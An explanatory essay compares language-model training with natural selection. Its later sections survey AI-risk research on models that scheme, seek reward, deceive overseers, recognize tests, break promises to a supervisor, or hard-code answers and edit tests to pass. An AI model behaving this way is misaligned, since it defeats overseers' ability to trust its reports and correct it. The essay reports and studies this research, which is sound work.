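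The larger effect came from another difference between teacher and student. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The teacher had this mode on and the student had it off. With thinking off, the student's score rose from 19.3% to 44.6% after distillation without any solution, closing 58% of the gap to the 63.1% that the original model scored with thinking on. But the students had inherited the habit of reasoning rather than learned to answer directly. Across the Qwen3 models, their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that normally closes a block of thinking.

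### Short answers from long reasoning

Developers also try to distill long reasoning into shorter answers, which take less compute to produce. The result depends on why the answers are short. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on 800 correct answers that the model had written while it could see the solution. They fine-tuned another copy on 800 correct answers that it had written unaided. The first set averaged about 2,000 tokens per answer and the second about 12,000.

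| Benchmark | Before | After training on short answers | After training on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 20.2% | 51.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 12.7% | 40.0% |
| MATH | 92.2% | 65.5% | 90.9% |

In a smaller comparison, answers written with the solution in view used words such as "wait" or "maybe" about nine times, while unaided answers used them more than 180 times. A model that can see the solution rarely needs to catch its own mistakes, so its text contains few examples of doing so. The student learns to write with the same confidence but doesn't have the solution that justified it.

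*Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) uses a teacher that sees only an instruction to be concise, so the brevity does not depend on a solution hidden from the student. The degree of compression also matters. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) fine-tuned models on multi-step problems and then trained them with GRPO. Models fine-tuned on examples that combined several operations in one written step still improved on problem lengths missing from the examples. Models that had seen only final answers did not improve at all, which in Hinton and Nowlan's terms means they had no switches left for learning to set.

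### Rewarding only the outcome

Training that rewards only the final result also changes the weights through the model's own text, but its effect is closer to the Baldwin effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 1% of the time when it answers at once and 99% of the time after sound reasoning. Fine-tuning it on the question and the bare answer gives a gradient of 0.99 for the answer's logit. Reinforcing a rollout that includes the reasoning gives a gradient for the answer of only 0.01 times the advantage, and the rest of the update falls on the choices within the reasoning. The model therefore gets better at working out answers, with little pressure to store this one, much as evolution can favor good learners without fixing what they learn. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes this general pattern as learning on a long timescale that makes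 learning on a shorter one more efficient.

Kim and colleagues saw such an effect when they trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with thinking mode off. The model's answers quickly became longer and expressed more doubt, although the reward depended only on correctness. With thinking mode on, the model had been writing far more, and GRPO shortened its answers while accuracy on new contest problems stayed largely stable. Training on the outcome reward thus increased or decreased the amount of reasoning, depending on which helped.

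Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, compared the two kinds of inheritance. They evolved 500 small networks that controlled a simulated cheetah, and each network also learned by policy gradient during ten 30-second episodes. In the Baldwinian version, offspring inherited their parent's initial weights, and in the Lamarckian version they inherited its weights after learning. In a third version, the networks did not learn.

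In one task, the cheetah's target speed rose slightly with each episode. Lamarckian inheritance did best, because the weights learned for one speed were a good start for the next. In the other task, the required direction alternated between forward and backward. Baldwinian inheritance did best and Lamarckian inheritance did worst, producing cheetahs that could only run backward. Learning rates evolved to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian inheritance but fell to about 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance, so the Lamarckian networks had nearly stopped learning. This task had only five runs in total, but the difference was large. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance suits a narrow range of tasks and Baldwinian inheritance suits a broad or quickly changing one.

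### Which reading fits which method

Training a language model on the results of reasoning and search is neither exactly Lamarckian nor exactly Baldwinian. In the Baldwin effect, nothing an individual learns passes into its genes, but a policy gradient raises the probability of the successful text itself, including any lucky guesses in it. Evolution strategies are closer to the Baldwin effect, because they update the weights using only the mutated models' scores, not the text those models produced.

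In training, the selected text is both the acquired trait and the means of inheritance, whereas Lamarck's account treats these as separate things, such as a longer neck and whatever passes its length to the offspring. Birdsong is a better parallel, since a young bird learns its song by copying what it hears. This kind of inheritance passes on only what the text contains, so a student can copy the confidence of a model that had seen the solution.

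| Method | What reaches the weights | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The move probabilities found by search | Lamarckian |
| Context distillation | The model's behavior with lessons in view | Lamarckian |
| Fine-tuning on shortened answers | The text of the answers | Lamarckian |
| On-policy self-distillation | A better-informed copy's token probabilities | Lamarckian, but it can pass on the habit of reasoning |
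| STaR, and GRPO with a reward for the final answer | Successful text, mainly its uncertain choices | Lamarckian in mechanism, closer to Baldwinian in effect |
| Evolution strategies with a reward for the final answer | Only the scores of mutated models | Baldwinian |

The Lamarckian methods should learn faster, because a teacher supplies a target at every token while a pass/fail check supplies one number per rollout. They should also lose more flexibility when the tasks change. Adhinarta and colleagues tested both predictions by training three models on coding problems with SDPO and GRPO. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on the two Qwen3 models. On problems the models had not trained on, GRPO gained 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points over 200 steps, while SDPO lost 0.5 to 9.9.

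The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on others. SDPO and GRPO reached similar average accuracy in the subject they trained on. After training on any of four sciences, SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. After training on tool use, however, SDPO raised it by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1. These results cover two early versions of self-distillation and may not apply to later ones.

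Copying from a teacher does not always reduce flexibility. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) found that on-policy distillation increased the range of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts, and that reinforcement learning afterwards raised its accuracy on a single attempt. Doing both at once worked less well. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, among models with similar accuracy, those trained by on-policy distillation gained more from later reinforcement learning than those fine-tuned on written examples.

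The Baldwinian reading also predicts that a model will stop reasoning through familiar steps when the length of its output is limited. Organisms that could easily learn the last few settings were under little selection pressure to be born with them. Similarly, a model without a length limit is under little pressure to shorten its reasoning. This fits the earlier experiment with an invented grammar, in which a limit of 256 tokens favored solutions that combined several steps into one.

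## Does it matter that one model is trained and not a population?

The cheetah experiments evolved 500 networks at once, but a developer usually trains a single language model. The model's rollouts vary and the reward selects among them, but its weights form one line of descent, in which each update overwrites the previous version.

### Variational and transformational change

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, distinguish two ways a system can change. In *transformational* change, the system changes because each member changes. Stars age as a group because every star passes through the same stages, and in Lamarck's account, giraffes grew taller as a species because each giraffe stretched. In *variational* change, the members differ, and the mix shifts as some types persist and others disappear, without any individual member having to change.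 Levins and Lewontin knew of no historical process with this form except the evolution of living organisms.

Training is variational at the level of behavior. When a model learns to factor an algebra problem more often, solutions that use factoring become more probable, but the text of each solution stays the same. The possible solutions form an odd population, because the model never writes most of them and they exist only as probabilities.

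At the level of weights, training is transformational because the one model changes. If a developer replaces a deployed model with the updated version, every copy changes together. But training doesn't fully fit Levins and Lewontin's description of transformational theories, in which internal forces drive the change and the environment only starts or blocks it. In training, the reward influences the direction of every update.

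### Consequences of a single line of descent

A single training run has no competing versions of the weights, so if an update damages the model, no undamaged version can take its place. But a single run also avoids *clonal interference*, which occurs when two cells in an asexual population acquire different helpful mutations. Their descendants compete, and one mutation usually disappears with the losing lineage. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) explains that this slows adaptation. In a training run, the model may check its arithmetic in one successful rollout and define its variables clearly in another. Both rollouts contribute to the same update, so the model can learn both habits at once, unless their gradients pull shared weights in opposite directions.

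Separate runs can't share what they learn in this way. If one run becomes better at geometry and another at algebra, the developer has two models that are each good at one subject. Sexual reproduction solves this problem for yeast. In an experiment McDonald describes, sexual populations kept all the helpful mutations the researchers measured, while asexual populations lost some and also accumulated harmful mutations linked to helpful ones.

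A single model also gives rare types fewer places to survive. In about 10% of 1,000 yeast populations, two types came to coexist, one attached to the container wall and the other growing at the bottom. Prompts can act as separate habitats for a model's behaviors, since a behavior can persist on prompts that training never uses. But on any one prompt, all the answers compete for the same total probability, and an ordinary checker doesn't reward an answer for being different from the others.

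Early events in a training run affect the final model. In Lenski's bacteria, the ability to eat citrate depended on earlier mutations with no obvious connection to citrate. Only one of the twelve populations evolved it, so a researcher with a single population would probably have missed it. Similarly, a developer who trains one model sees only one of the many ways training could have gone.

Sewall Wright's *shifting balance* theory of 1932 describes how a divided population might escape such accidents. Chance changes make one small group slightly less fit, which can put it within reach of a better combination of genes. Selection then improves that group, and its migrants spread the new combination. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, calls the theory influential but still controversial. One experiment with microbes, which did not include migration, supports part of it. *Heterogeneous Adaptive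 Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* reports that small populations found a more diverse range of good solutions than large ones, and that this helped only where the effects of mutations were likely to depend on one another. A single training run can also drift into a worse state by chance, but no neighboring groups can replace it or pass improvements to it.

Each gradient step changes the only copy of the weights, so an improvement doesn't have to spread through a population. In a population of ten million cells, a mutation with a 1% advantage needs about 1,600 generations to go from one cell to half the population. By a standard approximation, about 98% of such mutations die out by chance while they are still rare. In a model, a new behavior may still take thousands of gradient steps to become common among rollouts, as the macros did in the invented-grammar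 experiment.

### Training several models at once

*Population-based training*, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains several networks in parallel. It periodically replaces the weaker networks with copies of the stronger ones and randomly changes the copies' training settings, such as the learning rate. DeepMind used it to train programs that played the video games Quake III and StarCraft II.

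The method has had little use in training language models after pretraining. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested it with eight learners, each a copy of a model with 4 billion weights (9 billion for one benchmark). Each learner trains by ordinary reinforcement learning and periodically compares its validation score with the others' after the same amount of training time. The method leaves most learners alone. If a learner in the bottom quarter is moderately behind the best one, the method changes its settings at random. If it is far behind, it receives a strong learner's weights and a mixture of the two learners' settings, which the method then changes further.

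The table gives accuracy on logic puzzles in the last fifth of training. The best and worst learners are those with the highest and lowest validation scores.

| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight | Best learner | Worst learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Eight separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Well tuned | Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
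| Poor | Eight separate runs | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | Copying and changing settings | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

The separate runs with well-tuned settings differed only in their random seeds, yet the best and worst ended five points apart. A developer who needs only one model could train eight separately and keep the best, which would score 78.0%, almost the same as the best member of the interacting population. On this benchmark, the population helped mainly when the starting settings were poor. With those settings, the separate runs improved at first, then lost most of their gains and never recovered. Xu and colleagues report larger advantages over separate runs on three other benchmarks.

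Better settings explain only part of the gain. On a mix of tasks that included mathematics and programming, eight new runs with the population's typical final settings did better than runs with the original settings but worse than the population. The successful settings had also changed during training, so a fixed set could not fully reproduce them. Xu and colleagues conclude from these results and a test without copying that passing on partly trained weights also matters.

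This is Lamarckian inheritance, since a copy starts with everything the stronger learner has learned. It also reintroduces clonal interference. The method mixes the learners' settings but copies their weights whole, so a weak learner's one useful skill disappears when a stronger learner's weights replace its own.

In *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2024), selection among models can even take the place of the reward in computing a gradient. The method lets each policy reproduce at a rate that grows exponentially with its reward, then shifts each offspring toward the actions its parent took. This shift helps even though it doesn't use the rewards those actions earned, because parents whose actions earned more reward have more offspring.

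Suppose that every policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the better action gives a parent e (about 2.7) times as many offspring. About 73% of the next generation will have a parent that chose the better action. If each offspring adds 0.1 to the probability of its parent's action and rescales, the average probability of the better action rises from 50% to 52%. Without selection, imitation would leave the average at 50%. In mainly theoretical work, Nakashima and Kobayashi proved that imitation after selection follows, on average, the gradient of the population's growth rate. REINFORCE does something similar with one model by multiplying each gradient by the advantage.

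### Merging models

*Model merging* combines the weights of several trained models and so offers a kind of recombination. If the models started from the same base weights θ₀, the simplest recipe adds up their changes:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of model i, and λᵢ is how much of its change to include. Suppose one run improved geometry by raising one weight by 0.4, and another improved algebra by raising a different weight by 0.4. With both λ values at 1, the merged model has both changes in full, while a plain average has half of each. A child, by contrast, inherits each gene copy whole from one parent or the other.

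Merging two runs fails when they need opposite changes to the same weights. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning merge better than models trained by other post-training methods, across all the merging methods, learning algorithms and base models tested. The paper suggests this is partly because these models train on their own outputs and learn from failures as well as successes.

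*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good recipes, which set how much of each model to include in every layer, and scored the merged models on tasks such as mathematics problems. The population consists of recipes, and the parent models don't change. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimization, a statistical search method, can find similarly good recipes with many fewer tests.

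*Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) instead evolves the models themselves. It mutates one model by adding a fraction of the difference between two others, then mixes the result with the original. These mutations follow directions in which fine-tuning has already moved some model, so they are more likely to be useful than random noise across billions of weights.

A model can also be recombined with its own ancestors. *Extra-Merge* (2026) presents evidence, including tests on the Baichuan 2 models, that averaging recent checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can speed up pretraining. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges earlier checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run and uses the merged model, which is stronger and more stable, as a teacher for further training. Yeast researchers similarly cross an evolved strain with its ancestor, but they do it to find out which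 mutations helped.

### Selection among finished models

Developers save checkpoints, repeat runs and test several versions before a release. Choosing among these models is an outer selection that acts on whole models, as natural selection acts on whole organisms. It provides much less information than the reward does. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit, so a run with 1,000 updates, each on 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, could receive up to about a million bits. Choosing one of 27 finished models provides at most 4.8 bits.

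Those few bits can concern any difference between the models, including traits that no training reward measured. But the test may be noisy or narrow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, before releasing Llama 4. It also shows that choosing the best-scoring variant inflates a developer's rating. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average exceed that variant's true score by about two standard errors.

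Training on the test's own data has a larger effect. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning set from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Selection among models can then favor those that are good at pleasing Arena users, a skill that may not be useful elsewhere.

Across the industry, models form a population. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees of models that people had fine-tuned or merged from others. Related models resembled each other, which satisfies Lewontin's condition of inheritance. Some models have many more descendants than others, but this may depend on their size, license or publicity as much as on their behavior.

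### Selection among deployed models

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI lineages that replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. People influence the outcome by choosing which systems to deploy, fund or restore after a failure. They can judge only the behavior they observe, so selection may favor a system that merely appears to follow the rules.

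*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models such selection mathematically. A *lineage* is a set of copies of one agent, either the deployed instances of a model or its successive versions. In each generation, every copy must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and that within a generation it rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that make the rewarded choice produce two copies, and the others produce none.

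| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct after five generations on average |

The lineage grows fastest when its copies choose the task 80% of the time, even though an individual copy does best by always choosing it. A lineage that always chooses the task doubles every generation until the environment first rewards the rule, which leaves it with no copies.

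Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the opposite result, because it maximizes the expected reward of a single rollout. Brennan and colleagues found that small networks trained with REINFORCE moved toward a fixed choice in each situation. Networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward came closer to the best mixture when training kept replaying their past experience. Selection among lineages and selection among rollouts can therefore favor different policies, even with the same pattern of rewards.

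Instances of a deployed model usually share the same weights, so their choices differ only because of sampling. If a customer drops one instance and starts another, the weights stay the same. Customers' choices can change future behavior only if the developer trains on the successful outputs, or if one model lineage gains customers from another with a different policy.

The advantage of a mixture also depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each customer independently judges one instance, a lineage that always chooses the task grows fastest. When the risk is shared only half the time, a lineage grows fastest by choosing the task 88% of the time. This percentage also generally changes if copies that choose wrongly still leave some descendants. Brennan and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real language models match their choices to the frequency of rewards.

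The speed of this selection depends on the length of a generation. In the example, the lineage that chooses the task 80% of the time gains on the 95% lineage by about 15% per generation on average, so it would typically be about twice as large after five generations. That could take less than a day if a generation is one job, or years if it is a new model release. Chance also matters over so few generations, because the environment would reward the task five times in a row about a third of the time, and the 95% lineage would then be more than twice as large as the other.

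## What does the comparison with natural selection imply about AI risk?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based a prominent warning on selection among deployed models. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. AI systems differ, developers copy the designs that succeed, and some designs spread faster than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Designs that gather resources, resist replacement or deceive their overseers could then spread even if nobody wanted them to. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the biologist's sense: they help a design spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives.

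This argument relies on selection among finished systems, so it doesn't matter whether gradients or random mutations produced them. But it holds only if selfish traits vary among the available systems and help those systems spread. Customers may drop a system that deceives them, if they notice. Developers can remove a trait from the next version without waiting for the lineage to die out. And when only a few companies compete, luck, price and marketing may decide which designs spread.

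### Selection for reproduction, desire for other things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the comparison to training itself. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers can't choose what a powerful AI will want by choosing what to reward. The part of the argument that uses evolution has four steps:

1. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes.
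2. It produced people who want things like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with having descendants. Hardly anyone wants to maximize the number of copies of their genes.
3. Technology separated these desires from reproduction. People now use contraception and eat sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
4. Training will likewise give a model drives that go along with reward during training, and these will lead elsewhere once the model has options that it lacked in training.

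Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a system far more capable than people would act on such drives at humanity's expense. That conclusion needs separate arguments about power and capability.

The second step relies on selection alone. A hunter who looks for food because he is hungry leaves as many children as one who does it to spread his genes, if they behave the same way, so selection can't favor either motive. Likewise, a checker that scores only finished rollouts can't favor one motive over another when both produce the same rollouts.

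Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that the argument should compare training with a person's lifetime of learning, not with evolution. Evolution changed genomes, which don't directly specify what a person values. A genome specifies a brain that learns, with some built-in sources of pleasure and pain, and the person acquires values during life. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network that chooses the actions. People do often come to value what their built-in rewards reinforced, such as food and company.

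Pope also criticized the *sharp left turn*, Soares's 2022 prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. Human abilities did outpace genetic evolution, but Pope attributed this to learning and culture, which work far faster than genetic change. He argued that AI training has no comparable gap in speed because gradient descent acts directly on the learner.

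Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, had raised a related objection in 2021. The comparison with evolution assumes that an outer search will produce a second learning algorithm, much as evolution produced the brain. Byrnes expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, in which case training would again correspond to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution.

Byrnes rejected the analogy but was not optimistic about AI risk. His later *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that rewards based only on outward behavior can teach a model to hide misbehavior, because they penalize only what the developer detects. In the discussion that followed, a critic pointed out that hidden power-seeking earns reward only if its benefits arrive within the period that training counts, which is currently short. The critic still worried that training designed to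 produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones.

Defenders of the evolutionary argument can reply that they need only a weaker claim. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even intense training on an exact objective does not by itself create an internal version of that objective that the system pursues in new circumstances. One clear example is enough to show that this can happen, and neural networks provide one without any appeal to biology. In an experiment published that year, a program earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, it often ran to the right anyway.

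The objections are stronger against the fourth step, which predicts how training will turn out. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not have favored people who reasoned about spreading their genes. A pretrained model already has concepts of honesty, a user's wishes and reward, so from the first rollout it could be motivated to do what the developer wants or to do whatever earns reward. Gradient steps can also strengthen the right behavior much faster than evolution could, and a developer who notices wrong behavior can add new training examples. Human evolution shows that selection can miss its apparent target, but it is one case from a different mechanism and gives little evidence of how often training will miss or by how much.

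### Reward as a cause, not a goal

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner used the selection picture to argue instead that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward. In REINFORCE, the advantage only multiplies the gradient, and Turner compares it to a separate learning rate for each training example. The advantage normally does not appear in the prompt or the answer. If a model fixes a bug and the rollout earns a high reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to the fix, which need not involve the idea of reward.

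Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point, describing reward as a way for developers to select weights. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting tastes it and may come to want more. A breeder who keeps puppies from only the calmest dogs gives those dogs nothing, and would not expect the puppies to want to be chosen for breeding.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that these theorems can't describe learners in general, since they would imply that a person's own learning must turn them into a drug addict. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug. Likewise, a language model can't get direct reinforcement for a kind of reasoning that it never samples. This argument depends on what the model samples, so it weakens as models learn more about their own training and become more likely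 to reason about graders.

Critics replied that selection alone would favor reward-seeking once it appeared. A capable model that does what it expects the checker to reward will earn as much as one that tries to complete the task, and more whenever the checker is wrong. Critics also doubted that people are good evidence for Turner's view, because the human brain contains much more than a reward-based learner.

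Gradients complicate both positions. A gradient step is more like operating on one dog's brain than like breeding dogs. This supports the claim that the model doesn't receive reward the way a dog receives a biscuit. But an update also strengthens any reasoning about the grader that comes before a successful answer, so that reasoning could become more common for a while even if it earns no extra reward.

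### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, combined these ideas in their *behavioral selection model*. It describes a trained AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, or computations that influence its actions. For example, a simple pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. Patterns gain influence if the behavior they cause leads training to strengthen them.

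A researcher can draw a causal diagram to predict which patterns will survive. For a coding agent, the agent's actions affect which tests pass and what score a reward model gives. These determine the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence after deployment. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a certain outcome. A motivation tends to survive if pursuing its outcome also causes it to be selected.

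Suppose an agent is motivated to raise the reward number recorded in a log file. If it can only do so by passing tests, the motivation will gain influence. But if it can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the edit won't help the motivation survive.

Several kinds of motivation can fit training equally well:

| Motivation | What it pursues | Likely behavior after deployment |
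|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward itself | Continues to do what graders seem to reward |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that requires the AI to be deployed with its goal intact | Seeks power when it has a real opportunity |
| A mixture of motives | Many narrower aims that together earn the full reward | Depends on which aims the new situation triggers |

A schemer behaves well in training because bad behavior would cause training to change it or prevent its deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect schemers and reward-seekers to behave differently in some tests. If a developer credibly offers a high reward for a harmful action, a reward-seeker will take the action, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

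The motives that developers intend are often less fit than all three. If a test is wrong, a model that wants to write correct code gets less reward than one that wants to pass the test. The intended motives may still survive, because training stops before it finds the fittest behavior and many hacks never appear in the samples. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of equally fit motives and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. But Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models' misbehavior, such as hard-coding expected test answers, increasingly resembles what these motives would produce, though it is still somewhat incoherent.

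Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that developers test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This should remove obvious reward-seekers but could leave competent schemers that recognize the tests.

The model's proponents acknowledge several gaps. The basic model largely ignores *reflection*, in which an AI thinks about its own aims and revises them. Mallen wrote in a follow-up that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. The basic model also leaves out training that continues after deployment and ideas that copies of an AI pass to one another through shared memory, much as culture shapes human motives. Early accidents can matter too. For instance, an AI penalized for a clumsy hack may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

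### Two motives in one network

The prediction that different motives fit training equally well is based on selection alone. The ordinary policy gradient also favors strategies that are already common, so the base model's starting habits can determine which of several equally rewarded motives prevails. A new motive can also grow without replacing the old one, because they share the same network.

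Suppose one weight, a, sets how strongly a model does what its developer intends, and another, b, sets how strongly it follows the checker. On 95% of prompts, both weights favor the same answer, which has a logit of a + b. On the other 5%, the checker accepts the wrong answer, which has a logit of b − a. The model starts with a = 2 and b = 0, so it gives the accepted answer 88% of the time when the checker is right and 12% of the time when it is wrong.

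If the developer trains with exact ordinary gradients until the model gives the accepted answer 88% of the time on the faulty prompts, a is still about 2, while b has risen to about 4. The model now follows the checker when the two motives conflict, but its motive to do as the developer intends is as strong as before. If each member of a population had only one of these motives, the checker-followers would earn more reward and eventually replace the others. The network has both motives, so it could still show the intended behavior in a test where nothing activates checker-following.

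*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) similarly distinguishes training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motives. For example, developers hope that inoculation prompting will attribute a reward hack to following instructions, but Puria warns that it might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to particular cues. If developers remove a model's general knowledge of graders, training might still teach it to satisfy instructions to the letter, but without linking this habit to automated graders, so the habit could spread to work that people judge.

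### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives one reason why reward-seeking might beat a collection of narrower motives. It sorts rollouts into those that reason about how to earn reward and those that don't. The expected reward in one training environment is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Here p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward of rollouts that use it, and ℓ, the *local skill*, is the average reward of the others. It is called local because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to another. The *skill gap* is s − ℓ. Each skill improves with practice, at a rate that depends on its *learnability* and the share of rollouts that use it. If p starts at 0.1%, almost all rollouts initially train the local skill.

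In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win from an equal start if the skill of reward-seeking improves fast enough. Otherwise, the local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common.

Training in more environments favors reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than local skills do. In a simplified calculation, reward-seeking initially earns 0.2 more reward than local skill in every environment. Local skills improve separately in each one, so the gap shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 10 units. An update toward reward-seeking in one environment has a tenth as much effect in each of the others. The table shows how many environments are needed for reward-seeking to reach half of all rollouts.

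| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Ordinary gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 530 | 14 |
| 0.1% | About 5,100 | 26 |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | 38 |

Under the ordinary gradient, a tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments, which plots as a straight line on log-log axes, like the one in *Physics of RL*. Under the replicator equation, the same drop adds only 12 environments. In this version, selection explains why an advantage spreads. Shared weights produce the transfer, and the ordinary gradient's extra penalty on rare behaviors produces the straight line.

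The full model rests on several assumptions:

- Every rollout either is or isn't reward-seeking, with nothing in between.
- A single number for each environment describes the tendency to seek reward.
- Both kinds of rollout could eventually earn the full reward.
- Practice at the local skill doesn't improve the reward-seeking skill, or the reverse.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
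- The developer trains on all the environments at once, for as long as it takes the model to stop changing.

The main result also assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skills. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, in which similar environments shared more of what the model learned, gave the same general pattern. The simulations tested what follows from these assumptions but did not test whether language models satisfy them.

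One reader of the post wanted its model to include how much training each skill takes to learn. If reward-seeking is only useful on top of good local skills, further practice at those skills might increase reward more than learning to seek reward. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so the ability to generalize doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. Varied training may therefore favor general problem-solving as much as reasoning about graders. *Physics of RL* recommends testing the assumptions in small language models, where researchers can measure or set the skill gaps and transfer. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is a related attempt to measure selection pressures in real training.

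### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developer intends behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe about their graders. For each comparison, they followed three steps:

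1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, claiming that OpenAI's automated grader prefers one harmless coding style while another authority prefers the opposite. In one case, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
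3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used the grader's supposed style.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. The documents described what each authority preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so a model had no behavior to imitate. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

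They then tested four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader's style over each other authority's style grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Preferences among the other authorities changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at using the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

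In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
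|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one under the first belief and less often under the second, so training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Earlier experiments found that this kind of cheating sometimes leads to wider misalignment. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

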